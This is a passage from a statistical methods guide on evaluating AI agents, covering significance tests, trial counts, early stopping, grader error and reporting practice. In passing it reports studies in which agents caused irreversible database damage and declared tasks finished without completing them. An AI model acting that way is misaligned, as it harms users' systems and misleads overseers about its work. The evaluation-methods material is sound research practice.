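When each agent has one trial per task, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the outcomes differ. If b is the number of tasks that only agent A solved and c is the number that only agent B solved, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Tasks that both agents solved, or both failed, don't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any remaining task, as in a fair coin toss. When there are few such tasks, the evaluator can calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead of using z. Wang calls this the sign test.

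Suppose agent A solves 70 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 60. If 15 tasks were solved only by A and 5 only by B, the exact p-value is 0.04. If those counts are 30 and 20, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.20. Ignoring the pairing gives 0.14 in both cases, so readers need these counts as well as the two totals.

If the agents' outcomes differ on about 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 155 tasks, compared with 356 for each agent without pairing. With several trials per task, the evaluator should average each agent's trials on each task, then apply the standard error formula to the N differences between the two agents' averages. Entering every trial separately into McNemar's test would again treat related results as independent.

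Pairing isn't possible when both agents repeat a single task, because one agent's seventh trial has no special connection with the other's.

### How many runs to detect a small improvement

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison needs from the standard deviations in their coding experiment. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the improvement to detect, each agent needs

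n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The formula has a factor of 2 because both agents' averages contain error. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2, the result is 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs. The next table gives the results at 5% significance and 80% power for the lowest, median and highest observed standard deviations.

| Improvement | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
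| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run covers 500 tasks, so 9 runs per agent means 4,500 trials and 36 runs means 18,000. An agent whose scores vary less between runs needs fewer runs. With the standard deviation of 0.9 points implied by Claude Opus 5's results, 4 runs would be enough to detect a 2-point difference and 13 to detect a 1-point difference.

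The calculation treats σ as known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the run totals has to use a t-test, which sets a higher threshold to allow for error in the estimate. This makes little difference when the table lists 36 runs, and it raises 9 runs to 10. But the table lists only two runs for a 2-point improvement, and a t-test with two runs per agent would have only about 36% power.

The entries for one run are more misleading, because a standard deviation can't be calculated from a single value. Suppose an evaluator assumes σ is 0.7 when it is really 1.5, and runs each agent once. Any difference above 1.9 points will look significant, but the scores of equally good agents will differ by more than that 36% of the time.

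Results for individual tasks help when σ, the standard deviation of a single run's score, is unknown. On 500 tasks, the coin-toss model limits σ to at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Two single runs that differ by more than 6.2 points are therefore significantly different on those tasks, whatever the true σ. With several trials per task, the evaluator can estimate the within-task variance accurately enough to treat σ as known.

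The assumption that scores are normally distributed is less of a problem. Bjarnason and colleagues tested it for their twelve setups, and eleven passed. They acknowledge that with only ten runs per setup, the test would miss many departures from normality. The one failure could easily be chance. A better reason to accept the assumption is that each score averages 500 separate outcomes, although an outage that ruins a whole run would violate it.

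A bigger limitation is that every run used the same 500 tasks, so σ does not include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If ω² is 0.04, that choice adds a standard error of 0.9 points, which more runs cannot reduce. For a claim about similar coding tasks in general, 9 runs would then have about 42% power to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs would have about 18% power to detect a 1-point improvement.

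The formula treats the two agents' runs as unpaired. This is right for a claim about the 500 tasks alone, because both agents attempt the same tasks and the remaining randomness in their runs is independent. For a claim that extends beyond those tasks, pairing by task keeps ω² small.

### What happens when evaluators check early

Each extra significance test raises the chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents. This matters when someone tries to avoid the expense of hundreds of trials by running a small batch, testing for significance, and continuing only if the result isn't clear. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeated tests at the 5% level would find at least one difference between two equally good treatments.

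| Number of tests on the growing data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate data would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The chance is lower when each test includes all the earlier results, but it still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same problem for success-or-failure outcomes, with false-positive rates above 8% for two tests and 11% for four.

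According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers often mistake adding participants and testing again for a legitimate way to increase power. An evaluator who gets a p-value of 0.08 and then doubles the number of trials is making the same mistake.

### Fixing the number of trials in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of trials beforehand and test once. A pilot can supply the variances for the calculation:

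1. Run both agents on a sample of tasks, with at least two trials per task.
2. Estimate the within-task variances and ω².
3. Choose the smallest difference that would affect the decision, and calculate the number of tasks and trials.
4. Run the evaluation with fresh trials, and don't test for a difference until it is finished.

The evaluator shouldn't take the difference in step 3 from the pilot. If two agents have true success rates of 60% and 70% on one task, the measured difference with 20 trials per agent has a standard error of 15 points. A pilot can easily show a difference of 30 points, and the evaluator would then plan a study far too small to detect the real 10-point difference.

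### Planned early looks

A group-sequential design allows a fixed number of early tests but makes each one stricter. Pocock's version uses the same significance level every time. That level must be 2.94% for two tests, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

To distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, an evaluator can test twice. They run 198 trials per agent and stop if the p-value is below 0.0294. Otherwise, they run another 198 per agent and apply the same threshold to all 396. This maximum is 40 more trials per agent than the 356 in the fixed design. But if the difference really is 10 points, the evaluator has a 46% chance of stopping halfway, and the average is about 304 trials per agent. If the success rates are 60% and 80%, the evaluator will almost always stop at 198. If the agents are equally good, the average is 390, which is more than the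 fixed design uses.

O'Brien and Fleming's design sets a very strict threshold early on and relaxes it later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the threshold for z at test k of K equally spaced tests as c√(K/k), where the constant c keeps the overall error rate at 5%. For five tests, c is 2.04, so the threshold falls from 4.56 at the first test to 2.04 at the last, close to the usual 1.96. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data*, adding one early test of this kind to a fixed design increased the maximum sample size by only 0.4% to 3.8%.

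Pocock illustrated the five-test design with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. These are the cumulative numbers of patients whose tumours shrank.

| Test | CP | CVP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 11 of 27 | 13 of 24 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 18 of 40 | 17 of 36 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 18 of 54 | 24 of 48 | below 0.10 |
| 5 | 23 of 67 | 31 of 59 | 0.04 |

The difference would have been significant in a single test at the end. It is not significant under Pocock's threshold of 0.0158, and he considered the result "interesting but inconclusive". It just passes O'Brien and Fleming's limits, since z is 2.06 and the last threshold is 2.04. The evaluator therefore has to choose the design before seeing any results.

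### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

Group-sequential designs require a planned number of tests. A confidence sequence lets the evaluator check after every trial and stop for any reason. It provides an interval for each number of trials, with at most a 5% chance that any of the intervals misses the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary confidence interval, whose coverage holds only when the number of trials is chosen in advance.

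One standard formula for a success rate adds and subtracts

√( (n + 13) / (2n²) × log(20√((n + 13)/13)) )

where log is the natural logarithm and the 20 comes from the 5% error rate. The evaluator has to choose the constant 13 in advance. It makes the interval close to its narrowest at around 100 trials, and other values suit longer or shorter evaluations.

| Trials | Ordinary interval near 50% | Confidence sequence |
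|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 18 points | ± 33 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points | ± 15 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points | ± 8 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points | ± 5 points |

Reaching a half-width of 10 points takes about 236 trials instead of 97. More complex formulas give narrower intervals when the success rate is near 0 or 1.

An evaluator can instead compare two agents with a betting method. They run both agents on tasks in random order and count only the tasks that exactly one agent solves. They start with an imaginary $1, split evenly between the agents. When only A solves a task, the money on A grows by half and the money on B shrinks by half, and the reverse happens when only B solves it. If the agents are equally good, the game is fair, and the probability that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the total reaches $20.

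With 18 wins for A and 5 for B, the total is 0.50 × 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁵, or about $23, and B's share adds almost nothing. With 17 wins and 5 losses, it is only about $15. McNemar's test on a fixed 23 tasks would be significant at 17 to 6, so in this case being free to stop at any time requires only a slightly larger lead.

*Knowing When to Stop* takes a Bayesian approach and argues that the reason for stopping doesn't affect the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. That is correct if one accepts the prior, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate. An evaluator who checks continually and stops when the posterior favours one agent will still pick a winner too often when the agents are equally good. The paper's rule is safer for comparisons because it ends the trials when the interval is narrow enough, whichever agent is ahead. A minimum number of trials is still sensible,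 since a lucky streak of successes can make the interval look narrow too soon.

### How much early stopping saves

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) measured the savings by replaying published results for models that answer questions about images. They compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models on up to 14,400 questions, using Pocock's design and adding questions in batches of 100. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the whole set. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that comparing close models may require almost the full benchmark.

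Arviv and colleagues' method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The comparison favors their method, because it could use up to twelve times as many questions. They also report an 80% saving when measuring a single model to within 2.5 points. Most of that saving comes from accepting less precision, since the full set measures a model to within about 1.4 points. In a more realistic test of whether a new model was at least 2 points better than an old one, with both drawn from the top 15, the method used 63% as many questions as a fixed design.

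These savings come from using fewer questions, each of which every model answered once. An evaluator who repeats trials can also save by stopping early, as long as each batch contains complete tasks in random order. If the easy tasks come first, stopping early will give a score for the easy tasks only.

### Comparing several models or prompts

If none of ten new prompts helps, testing each against its own baseline at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false improvement. Comparing every pair among eight equally good models takes 28 tests and, at the same level, produces 1.4 false differences on average.

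The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each uses a level of 0.5%, and telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 605 trials per agent instead of the 356 needed for a single test. With 28 tests, it takes about 714.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's with more power. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four prompts have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Under Bonferroni, the threshold is 0.0125 for every prompt, so only the prompt with 0.004 is significant. Under Holm, the prompt with 0.015 is also significant, because the second threshold is 0.0167. The prompt with 0.03 exceeds the third threshold of 0.025, so testing stops. Arviv and colleagues did not apply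 such a correction when they compared several models, so their savings would be smaller with one.

The measured success rate of the winner also tends to be too high. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 50 trials, the highest score will be about 71% on average. A second set of trials for the winning prompt alone will give an unbiased estimate.

Proving that one option is the best can take a very large number of trials. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for choosing among actions that an agent might take after a failure. The rule names the leading action the winner only if its lead is larger than the combined uncertainty of the top two. When the true lead was 40 points, the rule named a winner 97.9% of the time with 128 trials per action. When the true lead was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even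 with 512 trials per action.

The rule needs that many trials partly because it uses Hoeffding bounds, which hold for any success rate but are wide. With three actions and a 5% error rate, the observed lead after 512 trials has to exceed 14 points. With the same number of trials, an ordinary test of two actions with success rates near 50% would detect a 6-point difference about half the time.

### How well rankings survive repetition

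An evaluator needs less evidence to put two agents in the right order than to prove that they differ. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and a true difference of 2 points on the same tasks, a single run of each agent ranks them correctly 83% of the time. Three runs of each raise this to 95%. With many agents, though, at least one pair is likely to be in the wrong order.

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems. They used English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each of the four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of the 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, so they recommend at least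 two runs.

Both figures probably make the rankings look more stable than they are, because the three-run ranking includes the runs being compared with it. A ranking from two of those runs will agree well with a ranking from all three. The finding that three runs remove all the reversals is true by definition. A fair test would need a separate, larger set of runs as the reference.

A ranking counts as unstable if even one of its 28 pairs reverses. None of the researchers' conclusions about significance changed between one run and three, which suggests that the reversals mostly involved models with similar scores. Grok-4 and o3-mini, for example, scored 79.7% and 77.5%, and the difference wasn't significant after Holm's correction.

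Repetition also made the scores only slightly more precise. The standard error fell by about 5% from one run to three. The paper describes this as roughly following a 1/√R law for R runs, but that law would reduce the error by 42%. Most of the error probably comes from differences between the 105 problems.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking on many random samples of the prompts to see how much it depended on the choice of prompts. The two least consistent models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the samples. The top two did so in 68% each, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The evaluation could therefore be used to identify the least consistent model, but not to reliably identify the most consistent one.

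A stable ranking may also come from repeating only part of an evaluation. *MiroEval* (2026) reports that four research agents kept the same order in three evaluations of 30 tasks. But only the language model that judged their work ran again, so the result doesn't measure variation in the agents.

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show how often the agents succeed. Xu and colleagues prove that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%. In their experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, independent tests agreed on the best recovery actions 85% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new trials. The tests agreed because nearly everything failed, which left the actions tied.

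## What published evaluations do and what a report should state

Published evaluations of agents built on closed reasoning models often run only one to five trials per task. That can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but reports often leave out the information needed to judge how reliable that average is.

### How many trials evaluators run

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested agents on 30 security exercises that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website and finding a hidden string. They built three agents on GPT-5 and ran each three times per exercise. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, was run only once per exercise because a usage cap limited the researchers to about three attempts a day. Their main result is that all four agents solved 19 of the 30 exercises.

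| Agent | Exercises solved at least once | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single agent | 19 | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| GPT-5 with a reviewer | 19 | 50 of 90 | 56% |
| GPT-5 with a reviewer and a planner | 19 | 53 of 90 | 59% |
| Claude Code | 19 | 19 of 30 | 63% |

The tie is misleading because the GPT-5 agents had three attempts at each exercise and Claude Code had one. Claude Code had the highest success rate, although its 95% interval runs from 46% to 78%. The researchers also conclude that the reviewer and planner made the GPT-5 agent more consistent. This conclusion has stronger support, since the 9-point gap between the first and third agents is about 2.5 standard errors on these exercises.

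*CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents that operate a computer, ran one trial per task for most models. It ran three for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and reports each model's first-trial success rate and the share of tasks it solved in at least one trial.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), which tests software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, also used three trials per task as its standard. On one of its benchmarks, which has only 50 airline-service tasks, apparently the same configuration of GPT-4.1 and the checker passed all three trials on 46% of tasks in one table and 56% in another. Chance could easily explain the difference, but a reader who saw only one table wouldn't know how much the score can vary. The paper also reports a temperature of 0 for all its agents, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's API rejects that value, so Claude probably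 ran at a different setting.

Larger numbers of trials are less common. The banking benchmark described earlier used eight trials per task, and the office benchmark used 20. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) reports 100 trials of each of six agents in 15 versions of a puzzle in which a simulated monkey has to stack boxes to reach a banana. Its tables give success rates without intervals. In one version the rates were 81%, 85%, 85%, 86%, 87% and 97%, and 100 trials are too few to distinguish the middle four.

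The KAMI benchmark of office-style computer tasks has the highest count, with about 240 trials per model and scenario. File names, database records and other details change from trial to trial, so each success rate describes a family of similar tasks. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 30 trials for each of three models in each of ten scenarios to find out why agents failed. All three models were open-weight and ran with reasoning switched off at a temperature of 0.4. Thirty trials is a reasonable number for finding common problems, but a sample of that size has about a one-in-five chance of missing a mistake that occurs in 5% of trials.

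### Developers' safety reports

AI developers also count attempts in different ways when they report that a model can't do something dangerous. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined early reports of zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted the tasks its model passed, where one success in 30 attempts was enough to pass. Google's Gemini report used the same kind of rule, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. The paper examined one document per developer, so its findings don't show how common each practice is.

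Counting a challenge as solved if any of many attempts succeeds makes sense for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can also try again. But the number of attempts greatly affects the result. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at a challenge has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. A reported 0% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the number of challenges.

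*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested nine models for irreversible damage, such as unwanted changes to a database, in a total of 2,128 trials. No task led to damage every time. One of the most capable models caused damage on only one task in 20, but in about half its trials of that task. A single trial could easily have missed the problem. Even after eight trials without damage, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the damage rate has an upper limit of 37%.

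*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AI safety testing to an early stage of drug testing, when regulators treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators required trials large enough to support their conclusions, with plans registered in advance. The paper argues that AI safety tests are informative as long as evaluators calculate which claims a given sample can support.

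### What papers leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failure. Each paper earned 0, 0.5 or 1 for each kind. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on ordinary question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and only two of the 12 papers fully disclosed the model settings.

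One person did all the scoring, and many of the papers are several years old, so the averages are only a rough guide to current practice. The scheme also has no item for uncertainty, so a paper could earn a perfect score after running one trial per task and reporting no interval.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) checked whether papers in a neighbouring field, the study of models that choose between fixed answers, reported uncertainty. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

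### Is cost a good reason for few trials?

Agent trials are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 trials, which used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per trial. Their models were open-weight, but at Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5, which is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a trial of that size would cost at least $2.13 before any discount for reusing text. Detecting a 2-point improvement in their experiment took nine runs over 500 tasks, which at $2.13 per trial would cost about $9,600 for each agent.

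Difficult tasks can cost much more than easy ones. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, an agent that reasoned before every action used an average of 17,000 tokens in the easiest scene and 4.5 million in a hard one. A hundred trials of the hard scene would cost at least $2,250 at the same price.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. Bouchari and colleagues could have run Claude Code's two missing trials per exercise for about $76, but the 60 trials would have taken 20 days under their usage cap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that limited time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous outside assessments of AI companies.

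These are good reasons to run a small evaluation and make a modest claim, but they don't explain missing intervals, which evaluators can calculate from the results they already have. An evaluator with 30 trials can report a success rate of 63% with an interval of 46% to 78%, and readers can decide whether that is precise enough.

Evaluators can also move trials to where they matter most. The main comparisons in *Think Before You Act* used about 50,000 trials, including 43,200 on a set of 800 function-calling problems. Each airline score came from only 150 trials. Running ten trials per airline task instead of three would have added 4,200 trials, or 8% of the total, though airline trials may cost more than average. Testing fewer models or prompts also frees money, and an early-stopping rule can save trials when the difference between two agents is large.

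### Planning and running the trials

The evaluator should write down the tasks, number of trials, stopping rule, agent's settings and grading rule before the first trial that counts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to adjust the evaluation until the result looks good. At least seven of the 27 papers in *Typed Decision Models* chose a design, metric or threshold after evaluating the model. Pilot trials are useful for finding bugs, but they shouldn't count towards the final result.

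Each trial needs a fresh copy of the environment, and the agent must not remember earlier trials. Evaluators can test whether the reset works. *No Task Fails Every Time* created a new database for every trial and compared copies to confirm that only timestamps differed. A similar check would catch leftover files, but evaluators also have to look for memory that the agent or its provider stores elsewhere.

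The evaluator can shuffle a single list of every combination of agent, task and trial number and work through it over several days, so that any change in the provider's service is spread evenly over the agents. Running too many trials in parallel risks hitting a rate limit, which may make them all fail together.

### Trials that end early

Trials that time out or crash can change a success rate more than chance does. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), GPT-4o got full marks in 11 of 18 trials. In five of the other seven, the session closed before the agent wrote its answer to a file.

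| How to count the five trials | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11 of 18, or 61% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 13, or 85% |
| As successes (the best possible case) | 16 of 18, or 89% |

The agent seems to have ended these sessions itself, which makes them failures. But this is the paper's inference, because the logs contain only a summary of each trial. If the provider's servers had closed the sessions, a rerun would have been fairer.

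With s successes and m unfinished trials among n, the success rate must lie between s/n and (s + m)/n. Reporting both limits takes one line and shows how much the unfinished trials could change the rate.

Dropping unfinished trials usually inflates the success rate, because hard tasks take longer and are therefore more likely to be interrupted by a failed connection. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of 50 trials on short tasks and 40% of 50 trials on long ones, so its overall rate is 65%. If 20 of the long trials crash at random and the evaluator drops them, the expected rate rises to 57 out of 80, or 71%. Rerunning the 20 trials on the same tasks brings the expected rate back to 65%.

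Agents make so many requests that even a low error rate can spoil many trials. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models used as measuring instruments, logged 52,988 attempted requests in its main experiments. Connection problems stopped 413 of them, or 0.8%. At that rate, 22% of trials with 31 requests would have at least one failed request. Retrying would save most of these trials, but an agent that stops at the first error would lose them all. In *CUA-SWE*, one client sent each request only once, while another tried up to ten times. A report should state the retry rule because its effects can be mistaken for differences between models.

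Limits on steps and time are part of the task, unlike connection errors. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents in engineering software, broke down 3,366 failed trials by cause. In 45% the agent ran out of turns, and in 49% it declared that it had finished without having earned any points. Excluding the trials that ran out of turns would have hidden nearly half of the failures. The researchers excluded only ten trials, all because of faults in the evaluation software, and reported the number.

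A report needs a separate rule for refusals. Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers that may refuse cybersecurity requests, and a caller can have Anthropic's API automatically pass refused requests to another model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. With this option on, an agent may use both models in one trial. Suppose the classifiers refuse requests in 20 of 100 security trials, and Opus 5 succeeds in 60 of the other 80. If the refused requests go to Opus 4.8, 8 of the 20 trials also succeed.

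| Treatment of the 20 trials | Success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback off, refusals count as failures | 60% | Opus 5 alone |
| Fallback on | 68% | The two models together |
| Leave the 20 out | 75% | Opus 5 when the classifiers don't step in |

All three rates are legitimate, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing them can change the score by 15 points. The right choice depends on how the finished product will handle refusals. *Don't Pass@k* treats refusals, formatting errors and partly correct answers as separate categories, each with its own estimated probability, instead of counting every result as a success or a failure.

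These defaults suit most evaluations of an agent as a product:

| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent reached a step, token or time limit | Failure |
| The agent gave up or refused | Failure, with a separate count of refusals |
| The provider still returned an error after a fixed number of retries | Rerun from a fresh start and report the number |
| Another model answered | A normal trial if the product uses the fallback, otherwise a refusal |
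| The grading software crashed | Grade the saved output again |

Reruns become less convincing when there are many of them. *PACE* (2026), a study of security controls for agents, reports technical failures as a separate rate and moves any result with more than 5% of them from its main table to an appendix, where it also lists the causes. The 5% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing a threshold in advance stops evaluators from excusing only the results they dislike.

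### Errors in grading

An agent that does the same thing every time can still get different scores if the grader is a language model whose answers vary. If an agent always succeeds at a task and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of its work at random, two trials will have different results 18% of the time. Grading one saved trial several times measures the grader's variation, while running new trials measures the agent's and the grader's together.

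A mistake that stays the same in every trial has the opposite effect. If the answer key for a task is wrong, the agent fails every time and looks perfectly consistent. Repeating the trials won't reveal the mistake, but reading a few of the failures probably will.

Grading errors also shift the success rate itself. Let p be the true rate, a the share of successes that the grader accepts, and b the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is on average

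q = a × p + b × (1 − p)

With a = 0.90, b = 0.05 and a true rate of 70%, the measured rate is 64.5%, however many trials the evaluator runs. Differences between agents shrink as well. Two agents that really differ by 20 points will differ by 17 on average, because the formula multiplies any difference by a − b. If a and b are known, the evaluator can solve for p:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Comparing the grader's verdicts with people's on a sample of trials gives estimates of a and b. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Claude Sonnet 5 graded all 396 trials, and three people graded the same trials without seeing its scores. The agreement between the model and the people had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive verdicts that the people shared) and recall (the share of the people's positive verdicts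 that the model found).

A grader's F1 score doesn't show whether the reported success rate is too high. If precision and recall are both 0.82, false positives and false negatives cancel out and the total number of successes is correct. If precision is 0.70 and recall is 0.99, F1 is still 0.82, but the grader counts 41% too many successes. Reports should therefore give the number of false positives and the number of false negatives.

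Calls to the grader can also fail. In *Emergence World* (2026), which simulates long-running communities of agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the agents' actions for violations in batches of 50. When a call failed, the software recorded the whole batch as free of violations. Up to 200 actions went unchecked in both the Claude and Grok simulations, compared with 50 in the Gemini simulation and none in the GPT-5-mini simulation. This error could only make agents look better behaved. Evaluators should record such grades as missing until the grading is repeated.

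### What official guidance recommends

None of the main official documents gives a minimum number of trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models and agents. The draft treats the number of trials per question as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft makes repeated trials sound optional, and argues that they should be a basic requirement. It points out that a company can avoid using an agent for tasks it always fails, but can't do this if the agent's failures are unpredictable. The Princeton researchers ran five trials per task in their own study of 14 models.

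An evaluation of consistency needs repeated trials. But when the goal is to estimate an average over tasks in general, requiring five trials per task would often waste money that could pay for new tasks.

The international guidance is similarly flexible. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI testing, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to run multiple trials per question, report how many they ran and report uncertainty. It also advises them to compare language-model graders with people, keep full logs, and record the model version, provider and settings. It does not cover evaluations of agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

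To avoid tuning prompts to the test questions, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and only 20% to 30% for the final score, though it calls these percentages only a rule of thumb. This split can make results much less precise. With 100 questions, one trial each and a success rate near 50%, scoring 25 questions instead of all 100 doubles the standard error from 5 to 10 percentage points. An evaluator who tests a finished agent without tuning anything can use nearly all the questions for the score.

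NIST's February report on statistical models is more specific about analysis. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark itself or similar questions in general, and to choose the interval accordingly. They also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The evaluator assumes that question difficulties follow a probability distribution and estimates them together with the models' abilities. On results from 22 models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it depends on extra assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. The method can also reveal suspiciously hard questions. For one agent and 20 tasks, the simpler formulas are probably a better choice, because that is too little data to check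 the assumptions.

### What to report

The example below is an invented evaluation of an agent that handles refund requests.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the agent correctly handle refund requests like those our company receives? |
| Agent | ExampleModel 3, with the exact model ID; support scaffold version 2.4 |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; 64,000-token output limit; no sampling parameters sent, because the API doesn't accept them; fallback off |
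| Provider and dates | The developer's own API, November 9 to 11, 2026, in shuffled order |
| Tasks | 20 requests chosen at random from October's requests |
| Trials | 5 per task, fixed in advance, with no early tests |
| Reset | New database and empty memory for every trial |
| Limits and retries | 60 steps per trial; three retries per request |
| Grading | A program compares the final database with the correct one. A person checked 15 passes and 15 failures, and found one wrong failure |
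| Unfinished trials | 103 started; 3 ended in provider errors and were replaced; 100 counted |
| Success rate | 75 of 100, or 75% |
| 95% interval for similar requests | 59% to 91% |
| 95% interval for these 20 requests | 69% to 81% |
| Consistency | 10 tasks passed all five trials, 2 passed none |
| Reasons for failure | 19 wrong results, 4 step limits, 2 refusals |
| Cost | $1.40 per trial, $144 in total |
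| Successes on each task | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, and 5 on each of the other ten |

Readers can use the last row to check the intervals. The success rates of the 20 tasks have a standard deviation of 34 points, so the standard error for similar requests is 34/√20, or 7.7 points. With only 20 tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of 1.96. For these 20 requests alone, the within-task variance is 0.095, so the standard error is √(0.095/100), or 3.1 points.

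Two of the three replacement trials succeeded, so counting the provider errors as failures would have given 73%. If one in 15 recorded failures is really a success, as in the grading check, the true count is closer to 77 than 75. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty from using only 20 requests. Unlimited trials on those requests would reduce the standard error of the estimated success rate on similar requests only from 7.7 to 7.0 points, while 80 requests with five trials each would roughly halve it.

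If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "The agent correctly handled 75% of refund requests (95% interval 59% to 91%; 20 requests, five trials each)."
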